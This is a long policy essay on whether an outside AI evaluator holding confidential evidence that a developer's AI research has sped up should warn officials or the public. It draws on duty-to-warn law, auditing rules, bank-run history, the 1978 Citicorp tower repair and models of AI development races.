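An evaluator would probably meet the first Tarasoff condition more easily than the other two. METR had a working relationship with Anthropic and had come specifically to assess its progress, so it was closer to the therapists than to the campus police. But METR had no power to restrain the company. It had found that research had sped up, which could lead to harm only through later choices by Anthropic and others. That danger is much less direct than a patient's stated plan to kill someone.

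Under *Thompson*, a threat to everyone would create no duty to warn. The majority's reasons apply only partly to AI, however. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, so warnings about them would not drown each other out as notices about thousands of offenders might. Most people also take no everyday precautions against faster AI progress. The court's doubt about the police still applies, because a government may have no duty to act on a warning. Tobriner's approach of telling whoever can control the danger makes more sense here. An evaluator following it would tell the developer's board and then a regulator.

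The auditor's rules already work this way, and they suit a corporate client better. A company's interest in secrecy is commercial, so an evaluator who tells a regulator does not expose anyone's private thoughts. Under these rules, the company also knows before the work starts what the auditor will report and to whom, so a report breaks no promise. Compulsory audits would also largely remove the threat of lost access, because a developer angry about a report would still have to let in the next evaluator.

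METR has none of this legal backing. Section 10A covers registered accounting firms. Its definition of a company includes one that has filed to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic has, so the section may already apply to Anthropic's financial auditor. But that auditor would have no duty to report that AI research had doubled in speed, because that breaks no law, though a misleading statement to investors about the speed might be illegal.

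Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the choice of trigger for a reporting duty matters. Anthropic was less sure in the private version than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. METR did not accuse Anthropic of breaking the law, so a rule like section 10A would not have required METR to report the difference. A rule like the British one might have required METR to tell a regulator soon after reading the private version, because an official who relied on the public version would have wanted to know about the doubt.

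The British rule is therefore the better model for an AI evaluator, but it could not be copied unchanged. It depends on a regulator with set responsibilities, which an auditor can use to judge whether something is significant. Evaluators also have no agreed way to measure acceleration comparable to auditors' accounting standards. A developer's own threshold could serve as the trigger for reporting at first, although the developer could rewrite it.

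Neither set of auditing rules covers what the auditor should do if the regulator receives the report and does nothing. The Berkeley therapists faced a similar problem when they told the police, who let Poddar go. The court still allowed the parents to argue that someone should have warned their daughter. An evaluator whose contract copied the auditors' rules would need a further step, such as permission to go to a legislature if the regulator had not acted after a fixed number of days.

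## Whether quiet handling is safer: failing banks

British bank auditors must report serious concerns to a regulator, which keeps most of what it learns confidential. Supervisors in many countries also keep such information from the public, because news that a bank is weak can make it fail. If a public warning about AI R&D acceleration could likewise cause the harm it was meant to prevent, a holder of confidential evidence would have a strong reason to tell only officials.

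### How a warning can cause the failure it describes

A bank lends money for years but lets its depositors withdraw at any time. Even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once, because it would have to sell its loans early for less than they will eventually pay. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of this problem in 1983, and Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) explains it with an example.

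One hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank puts the $100 into loans that pay $2 per dollar if it holds them to the end, but only $1 per dollar if it sells them early. It offers each depositor $1.28 for withdrawing early or about $1.81 for waiting. Twenty-five people turn out to need their money early, and the other 75 would rather wait. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells $32 of loans to pay them. The remaining $68 grows to $136, enough to pay about $1.81 to each of the 75.

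The 75 have to decide without knowing what the others will do. The table extends Diamond's example to show what waiting is worth as more people withdraw.

| People who withdraw early | Loans the bank must sell | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $51.20 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $71.68 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $72.96 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 79 | All of them | Nothing |

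Once 57 people withdraw, waiting pays less than $1.28, so anyone who expects that many withdrawals should withdraw too. If everyone reasons this way, the bank fails even though its loans are good. Diamond points out that an inaccurate newspaper story could start such a run, because even readers who know the story is wrong may expect others to act on it.

Suppose instead that the warning is true, and the loans will pay only $1.50. If nobody panics, the bank can give the 75 patient depositors $1.36 each, which is less than it promised but more than they would get by withdrawing early. But now only 35 withdrawals are enough to make waiting the worse choice. If the loans will pay less than about $1.41, waiting is worse even when nobody panics, so the bank will fail as soon as depositors understand its position. Keeping quiet can therefore save a sound bank or a moderately weak one. For a bank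 in the worst condition, it only delays the failure, and the depositors who find out first get paid in full at the others' expense.

A bank run needs news that nearly all depositors see and know that others have seen. A confidential report to a supervisor does not spread that way. Deposit insurance also protects a bank, because people who are sure of getting their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it. Diamond notes that a government can make this promise more credibly than a private insurer because it can raise taxes to pay for it.

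### What American supervisors do in private

Under American law, a supervisor's examination records and its correspondence with a bank are "confidential supervisory information", according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). Banks must keep this information secret too. Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Confidential Supervisory Information and FOIA Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, generally forbids disclosure without its approval, and that the Federal Reserve has broadly similar rules. Besides preventing runs, the secrecy encourages banks to be candid, since a bank would tell its examiners less if it expected them to publish what it said.

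Before closing a bank, supervisors can take several private steps. Examiners send the board a list of faults to correct. They can also lower the bank's confidential rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5, and negotiate a memorandum of understanding in which the bank agrees to fix the problems. If that fails, they can move to formal enforcement while the bank looks for new investors or a buyer. Regulators try to close a bank on a Friday so that the FDIC can reopen it under new management on Monday.

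In 2026 two agencies proposed loosening the secrecy. The FDIC's board approved its proposal in June, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued one in August. Simpson Thacher says that banks would generally no longer need case-by-case approval to share the information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the OCC's version would also let banks share some of it publicly without telling the agency first, if they met certain conditions, and that heightened confidentiality could end after 25 years. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* adds that trade associations could receive anonymised information to publish in aggregate.

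These changes would mostly help banks do business, and depositors would not learn from them in time that a particular bank was in trouble. The agencies still treat leaks as a serious danger. According to the FDIC, they promised in July to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a breach of its confidential data.

### Northern Rock, 2007

Northern Rock, then Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, told its regulator on 13 August 2007 that it was having trouble raising money. The Bank of England heard the next day. *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009) recounts that the authorities tried for a month to solve the problem privately, perhaps by arranging a takeover. They failed to find a buyer and decided to give the bank an emergency loan.

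According to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, the BBC reported the rescue of Northern Rock at 8.30 pm on 13 September, before officials had settled the terms, which they did overnight, and the announcement came at 7 am. Queues formed outside branches that day. Savers withdrew about £4.6 billion over a few days, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). The queues disappeared after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits, but savers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month.

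Many of the people in the queues acted sensibly. British deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so someone with £50,000 in the bank could have lost £18,300. Britain also had no special procedure for closing a bank, so savers might have waited months for the insured money.

Secrecy had not stopped better-informed creditors from leaving. Savers' deposits made up only 23 per cent of Northern Rock's funding by that summer, and much of the rest came from professional investors. These investors stopped renewing their loans before the savers, who had the least information, withdrew their deposits. Shin argues that this earlier run, "out of sight of the television cameras", was the decisive one.

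The Independent's *Bank chief defends money market cash injection* reports that Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor, told MPs he had wanted to support Northern Rock covertly but that legal advice had ruled it out. He said covert support would not have caused a run. The Treasury Committee put more weight on poor preparation, concluding that the authorities should have announced the rescue within hours of deciding on it and had failed to plan the deposit guarantee in advance. If the guarantee had been announced with the rescue on 14 September, savers would have had much less reason to queue.

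King got his secrecy a year later, when the Bank of England made emergency loans to two much larger banks, RBS and HBOS. The loans came to £61.6 billion, according to the blog Left Foot Forward, and the public did not learn of them for about a year. This is the best British example of quiet handling, because the banks got help before the public found out. But the government also announced large injections of public money into the banks that autumn, so we can't attribute the rescue to the secret loans alone.

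The Treasury had guaranteed the Bank of England against losses on the loans without telling the two parliamentary committees that should have known. UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010) reports that the Treasury Committee criticised this omission but showed some understanding of the need for secrecy. Liam Byrne relied on a similar distinction, between telling the public and telling a committee in confidence, when he asked Anthropic to show his committee METR's unredacted report confidentially.

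### IndyMac, 2008

On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer published letters to the regulators of IndyMac, a California mortgage lender with $32 billion in assets. He wrote that the bank "could face a failure if prescriptive measures are not taken quickly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal regulators seize crippled IndyMac Bank*. An analyst quoted in National Mortgage News' *Schumer's IndyMac Queries Raise Eyebrows* warned at the time that the letters could cause a run.

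Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) closed the bank on 11 July. *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008) named the run that followed the letter as the immediate cause and said the letter had taken away the time IndyMac needed to recover. According to AP, Schumer replied that the regulator had been asleep and was "blaming the fire on the person who called 9-1-1".

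The evidence mostly supports Schumer. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) put the withdrawals higher, at $1.55 billion, but concluded that the bank was already likely to fail. In March the FDIC had estimated that IndyMac needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new investment to survive. An official at the Office of Thrift Supervision told the inspector general that the letter had scared off investors, and named one firm. That firm's head said it had never been seriously interested and that the letter had not affected its decision.

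IndyMac therefore looks like the bank in the model that could not be saved because its loans were too poor. The letter probably changed the date of the failure but not the outcome. It also gave depositors with balances above the insurance limit a chance to withdraw their money.

The regulator had already had years to act while its findings were secret. It had sent as many as 40 examiners to the bank and, apart from a brief downgrade in 2001, had rated it 2 out of 5 until early 2008. Its first enforcement action, an informal one, took effect on 20 June 2008, six days before the letter. IndyMac was not on the list of problem banks that the regulator gave the inspector general that month. The regulator had also let IndyMac count $18 million received in May as if received in March, which let the bank report a healthier level of capital. Outsiders had little chance of noticing these mistakes while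 the records stayed secret. The FDIC later estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $10.7 billion.

If Schumer had sent the same letter privately, there would have been no run. But the regulators already knew most of its contents, so a private letter would probably have achieved very little.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are faults that examiners had told it to fix. That was about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision of the bank. In November 2021, sixteen months before the failure, examiners issued six findings about how the bank managed its cash, but they kept rating its cash position as satisfactory. They did not lower any of the bank's ratings until August 2022.

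Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The draft the Federal Reserve later published is dated 10 March 2023, the day California's regulator closed the bank.

The Federal Reserve called its own approach "too deliberative" and said it put too much emphasis on gathering more evidence and reaching consensus. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for recommending enforcement, which could have delayed action.

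The run on Silicon Valley Bank was started by the bank's own announcement, not by a supervisor's warning. On 8 March the bank said that it had sold $21 billion of securities, would take a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, together about 85 per cent of all deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days. Most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above the insurance limit, and many of its customers were technology companies and investors who all heard the same news at once.

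If the examiners had published their findings in November 2021, they might have started a run then. But interest rates had not yet risen sharply, so the bank would have had smaller losses on its securities and more time to raise money. It is hard to know which effect would have been larger. The secrecy did let the bank keep operating below its supervisors' expectations for over a year.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve released many of the confidential letters and ratings, explaining in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* that the public interest now outweighed the need for secrecy. Outsiders could then check the Federal Reserve's account of its own mistakes against the documents, but the release came seven weeks too late to help any depositor.

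### When publication calmed a panic

In early 2009 investors knew that large American banks faced heavy losses but could not tell which were in the worst trouble. Supervisors ran stress tests to estimate how much each of the 19 largest would lose in a deep recession, and published the results bank by bank on 7 May. They found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital between them. The banks raised most of it from private sources within months, and Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later described the tests as one of the turning points of the crisis.

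The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise enough privately, so it is hard to say how much of the calm came from the information and how much from the money. Share prices had also started to recover in March. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but not by how much, so they did learn something new from the published figures.

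European regulators had less success in July 2010, probably because their tests were too easy. They published results for 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

Whether disclosure helps also depends on what people already believe. Suppose investors will fund a bank only if they expect it to be worth at least 100. If three banks are worth 110 and one is worth 80, the average is 102.5. Investors who can't tell them apart will fund all four, and disclosure would cut off the weak one. If two are worth 110 and two are worth 80, the average is 95, so no bank gets funded without disclosure, and disclosure rescues the two good ones. Goldstein and Leitner (2018) reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*. In *Runs versus Lemons*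 (2017), Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon add that a government with more money for rescues can disclose more, since it can stop any run that follows.

### What an AI evaluator lacks

A bank supervisor can order a bank to fix its problems, the FDIC can protect depositors, and both know how to close a bank over a weekend. METR had none of these powers at Anthropic, and no fund compensates people if AI progresses faster than they had prepared for. While METR's evidence stayed private, only Anthropic could act on all of it, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to carry on.

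Telling the public about AI acceleration also carries little risk of anything like a bank run. Depositors who hear that a bank is weak can make it weaker by withdrawing their money, but public alarm about faster AI progress would not speed it up further. Rival developers might speed up in response, but that is mainly a reason to withhold technical details, not the finding that progress has accelerated.

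Officials who receive the evidence in confidence could use the time before it becomes public to commission a second analysis, prepare an emergency response or negotiate with the developer. But the supervisors of IndyMac and Silicon Valley Bank had the evidence, staff and legal powers to act, and still let most of their time go by. Officials with no established powers over AI research would probably find it even easier to wait.

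A holder who agrees to stay quiet should therefore ask what the officials plan to do and by when. A few weeks might be enough for them to prepare a response and announce it together with the warning. In 2007, the British authorities guaranteed Northern Rock's deposits only after news of the bank's trouble had come out. An open-ended promise of silence could leave the public to find out after the professionals have acted, as the bank's savers did.

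## Quiet repair without public warning: the Citicorp tower in 1978

The supervisors who kept quiet about IndyMac and Silicon Valley Bank did too little with the time they had. In New York in 1978, a small group of engineers, bankers and city officials concealed the danger that the Citicorp tower might collapse, but they used the time to repair it. The public learned the full story 17 years later from Joe Morgenstern's *New Yorker* article *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (1995), which portrayed some of those involved as heroes and none as villains.

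### The flaw

The bank Citicorp opened its 59-storey tower in October 1977. A church owned one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, put the tower on four nine-storey columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at each corner. Diagonal steel braces carried the force of the wind to the columns. A tuned mass damper near the top, a 410-ton block of concrete, reduced swaying but needed electricity.

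LeMessurier's design called for welded joints in the braces. The steel company proposed bolts, which were cheaper, and his New York office agreed in 1974. LeMessurier said he found out only in May 1978, but *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* (Kremer, 2002) reports that one of his senior managers said the two of them had discussed the change when the company proposed it.

In June 1978 a student phoned LeMessurier about the tower. In *Citicorp Building*, Lee DeCarolis says he was the caller and passed on his professor's doubts about the columns, but knew nothing about diagonal winds. Another student, Diane Hartley, had calculated that diagonal winds would put 42 per cent more stress on the building than head-on winds. Holland (2025) reports in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse* that one of LeMessurier's engineers persuaded her that she was wrong.

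LeMessurier rechecked the design for a lecture and got almost the same result as Hartley, a 40 per cent increase in the wind force on some braces. The load on their bolts rose by 160 per cent, because bolts carry only the difference between the wind pulling a joint apart and the building's weight pressing it together. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises to 140, they carry 65, which is 2.6 times as much. His team had also left out a standard safety margin. By his reckoning, each joint needed 14 bolts and had four.

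He took the figures to wind-tunnel experts in Canada, who told him the real stresses could be higher still. He then compared the strength of the weakest joint, on the thirtieth floor, with New York's weather records. With the damper running, the chance of a storm strong enough to bring down the tower was 1 in 55 each year. *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), a review by the American Society of Civil Engineers, gives 1 in 50. But the same storm could easily cut the damper's power, and without the damper the chance was 1 in 16 each year.

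LeMessurier later wrote that collapse by the end of the century had been a "100% probability". His own odds imply a lower risk, though one still far too high for an occupied office tower. At 1 in 16 a year, the chance of at least one storm strong enough to bring the tower down in 22 years is 1 − (15/16)²², or about 76 per cent. At 1 in 55 a year, it is about 33 per cent.

### Whom LeMessurier told

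Morgenstern's account gives the order in which people heard.

| Date in 1978 | Who heard |
|---|---|
| 26 July | The Canadian wind-tunnel experts |
| 31 July | The architect's lawyer, then LeMessurier's insurer, which warned him not to discuss it with anyone else |
| 1 August | The insurer's lawyers; Leslie Robertson, an engineer they called in; and the architect, Hugh Stubbins |
| 2 August | Citicorp's executive vice-president, then its chairman |
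| 3 August | The repair contractor |
| 7 August | The Red Cross |
| 8 August, morning | The public, through a misleading press release |
| 8 August, afternoon | The acting building commissioner and nine other city officials |

LeMessurier told city officials everything, including his own firm's mistakes, and they praised his candour. But he didn't tell them until eight days after he first spoke to a lawyer, and a few hours after the bank had given the public a false explanation.

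Welders started almost immediately. They worked from 8 pm to 4 am, seven nights a week, welding two-inch steel plates over more than 200 joints. LeMessurier kept recalculating which joint was the most dangerous so that they could repair it next. Robertson had sensors fitted to the steel and hired forecasters to predict the wind four times a day.

Robertson also insisted on an evacuation plan, a subject LeMessurier had dreaded raising. If forecasters predicted dangerous winds, the police and the mayor's emergency staff would clear the tower and its surroundings, and the Red Cross would mobilise up to 2,000 workers. Kremer reports that the plan covered 156 city blocks and cites a Red Cross estimate that a collapse could kill up to 200,000 people.

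Hurricane Ella headed for New York on 1 September. LeMessurier told the bank that the tower could by then survive a storm expected once in 200 years, provided the damper was working. The hurricane turned out to sea. The welders finished in October, after which the tower could withstand a 700-year storm even without the damper.

### The cover story

Citicorp said in a press release that its engineers had recommended some extra welding and "have assured us that there is no danger". The bank explained the work as a response to new wind data. This explanation had a little truth in it, because one of the Canadians had mentioned that winds might be slightly stronger than the original tests assumed, and LeMessurier had passed this on to the bank as a possible cover story. The acting commissioner repeated the explanation to reporters after LeMessurier had told him the truth. A newspaper strike then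 closed the city's main papers before a *New York Times* reporter could question LeMessurier.

He later defended these statements as "white lies" that spared people unnecessary terror. There is a reasonable case for the secrecy, if not for the lies. The city knew about the danger, the engineers knew how to fix the tower, and the owner had agreed to pay for the repair, which would take weeks. The tower was in danger only in severe winds, and forecasters could usually predict a hurricane hours or days ahead. An announcement in August might have frightened people away from that part of Manhattan for the rest of the season, even on calm days, when they were safe.

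Kremer objects that the people who kept the secret denied everyone else a choice. Tens of thousands of people lived or worked nearby, and some would surely have chosen to stay away during hurricane season. The evacuation plan only partly made up for this. Robertson worried more about a sudden tornado than a hurricane, because a tornado would have given nobody time to leave.

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an almost identical case in *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*. It commended the engineer's prompt report and repair plan but judged the secrecy unethical. The board accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim, but the repair would take months, and in the meantime thousands of people would be protected only by an untested evacuation plan. In the board's view, the engineer should have told the client that he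 would go to the authorities unless the client promptly produced its own plan to inform them. Telling the city engineer was not enough, because he kept the secret too.

The board relied on an earlier case that comes closer to an AI evaluator's position. An owner hired an engineer to inspect an apartment building and required him to keep his report confidential. The owner then told him that the wiring and machinery broke safety codes. The engineer did not tell the authorities, and the board ruled that he should have. The society's code forbids engineers to reveal a client's information "except as authorized or required by law or this Code", and it puts public safety first. An engineer's client, like an auditor's, can therefore know in advance that the promise of secrecy has a limit, but METR has no professional code of this kind.

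In July 2026, columns buckled in a tower at 235 East 42nd Street, a few blocks from the Citicorp tower, and officials evacuated buildings around it. They could not have hidden this emergency. The B1M's *What really happened at 235 East 42nd Street* (2026) describes crowds gathering outside to watch, while the developer called the problem a typical construction mishap. The incident is some evidence that people who hear of a dangerous building do not always panic, though one incident can't show how New Yorkers would have reacted in 1978.

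Fear of panic also can't explain why the secrecy continued after October 1978, when the tower was safe. LeMessurier discussed the building in a paper for other engineers in April 1995 but left out the crisis, although the *New Yorker* had finished checking its article about two years earlier. Engineers Ireland says he also did not try to change the city's building code, which still didn't explicitly require engineers to consider diagonal winds. If he was right about the danger, other engineers could have been making the same mistake for 17 years.

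Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation* (2025), which draws on LeMessurier's private file on the crisis and Morgenstern's interview notes, suggests less flattering motives. A review in the trade magazine ENR, *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, says the book diminishes some, but not all, of the credit LeMessurier had received. Greenburg told Holland that LeMessurier expected disclosure to ruin his career. The architect and the bank also stood to lose from publicity. Their belief that the public could not cope with the truth may have been sincere, but it also served their interests.

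### Whether the tower was in danger

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since questioned LeMessurier's calculation. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) simulated a similar tower with modern methods and found that diagonal winds put 20 to 30 per cent less demand on the main columns and braces than head-on winds did. However, they had no access to the tower's own wind-tunnel data, so they used measurements from a model of an isolated building in open country.

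One of them later examined figures from the original 1975 tests, which had included neighbouring buildings. Duthinh (2020), in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, concludes that LeMessurier probably treated a diagonal wind as two head-on winds and added their effects as if both peaked at the same moment. The peaks rarely coincide, but computers in 1978 could not track the changing loads on every part of the tower, so he had to simplify somehow.

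In *Blown Away* (2019), a post for NIST, Duthinh wrote that the repair would have been unnecessary if the tower had been safely designed for head-on winds. It may not have been, because LeMessurier's team had left out a safety margin, which would presumably have weakened the joints in head-on winds too. Park and colleagues chose the steel sizes for their simulated tower themselves, so their results can't show whether four bolts per joint were enough in the real one. Robertson's office also suggested in 1995 that the problems were worse than LeMessurier had admitted. LeMessurier may therefore have been right to strengthen the building even if he was wrong about diagonal winds.

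Secrecy made the possible error harder to find. Duthinh thinks even the 1970s measurements should have shown that head-on winds were the greater threat. Someone might have noticed this if more engineers had seen the data, although Robertson and the Canadian experts saw LeMessurier's case and did not stop the repair. A mistaken repair would at least have been fairly cheap, with estimates ranging from about $4 million to more than $8 million for a building that had cost $175 million.

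### When quiet repair is defensible

The best arguments for secrecy at Citicorp depended on four conditions. Evidence of AI R&D acceleration meets them poorly.

| Condition | Citicorp tower | AI R&D acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knows how to fix the problem | Weld plates over the joints | Slowing down might help, but nobody has agreed by how much or for how long |
| The people keeping the secret control the fix | LeMessurier designed it and the owner backed it the same day | An evaluator controls nothing, and a developer controls only its own pace |
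| The repair has a deadline | About two months, with the worst joints first | No date by which the danger will have passed |
| An authority knows the facts | Ten city officials heard everything | Governments can read METR's conclusions, but Anthropic refused a UK committee the full evidence |

The lack of a deadline is especially serious because the danger may grow for as long as a developer keeps quiet about acceleration and continues its research. At Citicorp, each night of welding made the tower safer while the public remained unaware. LeMessurier could also measure his progress. With the damper running, the storm needed to bring down the tower rose from a 55-year storm to a 200-year storm. An evaluator has no similar way to show that a developer's private precautions are working.

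Robertson's role was closer to an evaluator's than LeMessurier's was, because he was an outsider who had access to the evidence and had not made the mistake. He refused to rely on the damper, demanded a check of the whole structure, and got the bank to plan for the worst. He could do this privately because the bank was already committed to the repair. METR could press a developer in the same way, but it would have much less reason to stay quiet if the developer had not agreed to change anything.

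Some AI dangers could meet all four conditions. Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw in the system that protects a company's models from theft. The company can fix the flaw within days and tell a security agency, while an early announcement would help thieves. A developer that wanted an evaluator to stay silent about acceleration would first have to create the missing conditions by committing to a specific slowdown, setting an end date and showing a regulator the evidence. The evaluator should also insist on publishing an account afterwards and refuse to support any false reassurance in the meantime.

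## Whether a warning would start a race or a panic

LeMessurier defended his secrecy about the Citicorp tower as a way to spare people terror. A holder of evidence of AI R&D acceleration also has to worry that a rival developer or government, on learning that someone else is pulling ahead, might cut its safety work to catch up. Researchers have studied races mainly with mathematical models, but much of what they know about panic comes from survivors of real disasters.

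### Why rivals cut corners

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of several teams racing to develop the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its skill minus *s*.
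3. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team.
4. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader must keep *s* at or below that level to avoid being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level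 of at most 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it can take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, more information also increases it. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams under three assumptions about what they know.

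| Maximum skill (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Neither team knows any skill level, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but AI companies already know a lot about their own progress. A warning would mostly tell them about each other, which moves them from the fourth column towards the fifth. That lowers the danger in the first row, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing the race, but raises it in the last row, where the teams hate losing to each other as much as they hate a disaster. The model therefore gives no general reason to keep companies from learning about their rivals.

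Later work supports this mixed answer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. When states learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart and harder if they find they are close. The model also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, and the older model assumes the most decisive race possible, in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

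METR's finding concerned Anthropic's pace rather than its position, so a rival that was level with Anthropic in October would learn that it may soon fall behind. The result stated in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that this could make the rival less careful. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, if the laggard is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

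### The assumptions behind the models

All these results depend on how much the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries to build superintelligence, in which the winner's advantage can range from nothing to everything. It argues that if the danger of losing control of the technology outweighs the benefit of winning, self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium. Companies have less reason to take risks if they expect several of them to stay profitable, because a rival's lead is then less threatening.

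Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team already knows how dangerous its choices are. A real warning could change what teams believe about the danger. After reading that AI is speeding up AI research, a developer might conclude that it needs to catch up, or that its own models are about to become harder to control. The model covers only the first reaction.

Companies may also want to know whether their rivals have slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), if the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the others stop. If firms can't easily see whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the others to quit first. An evaluator with access to several companies could confirm that each had kept a promise to slow down without revealing how good any company's models were.

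Nobody has shown that real AI companies behave as these models predict. The models are most useful for working out what a warning should contain. Stating only that one company has doubled its pace gives rivals a reason to hurry, while adding evidence of the danger and of what each company is doing about it also gives them a reason to slow down.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Telling only a government does not remove the danger of a race. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard prepared a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The letter warned that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter in October, and Roosevelt set up a committee within days.

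The committee's first grant for experiments was only $6,000, and the work went slowly until a British report concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the programme, by then called the Manhattan Project. The letter was therefore one of several causes, but it helped to start a weapons programme without any public warning.

Einstein and Szilard had asked for much of this. Their letter recommended speeding up the experiments and securing a supply of uranium. An AI evaluator who briefs a government could instead recommend emergency planning or talks with rivals. But officials may still draw their own conclusion from the facts, and if the briefing is confidential, outsiders have no chance to argue with that conclusion.

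The evidence about Germany was also thin. A halt to uranium sales suggested that German officials were interested in uranium, but gave little indication of how close they were to a bomb. In 1942 they decided against a full-scale effort to build one, and by late 1944 Allied investigators had found documents showing how little progress Germany had made. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, the two sides had turned out to be far apart. But the United States had already built a huge programme and continued it. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail.

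Publishing technical results had risks too. Early in 1939, Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work on chain reactions secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and in April published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. That same month, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about the military uses of uranium. The French paper may have prompted some of them, although German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months before. Szilard wanted to warn a government without publishing results that a rival could use. An evaluator who publishes the size of a speed-up but not the training methods behind it makes a similar distinction.

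The closest modern parallel to the letter would be a report that a foreign developer had sped up. An evaluator with such evidence would need to say how far ahead the developer was and how uncertain that estimate was, because officials who hear only that a rival is moving fast may assume the worst.

### Whether the public would panic

Sociologists have found that mass panic is rare in disasters. Enrico Quarantelli, who studied survivors' accounts, argued in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) that people flee in panic when they think the way out is closing and they may soon be trapped. Frightened people more often look for information, stay with people they know and help strangers. When aircraft hit the World Trade Center in 2001, about 99 per cent of the people below the damaged floors got out, most by walking down the stairs in an orderly way.

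In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that researchers should study how officials and other powerful people fear panic, cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. Officials who expect the public to panic may withhold information that people need to protect themselves, and so do more harm than the panic they feared. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for example, the mayor moved about 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to stopping looters, partly because of reports of violence that later turned out to be exaggerated.

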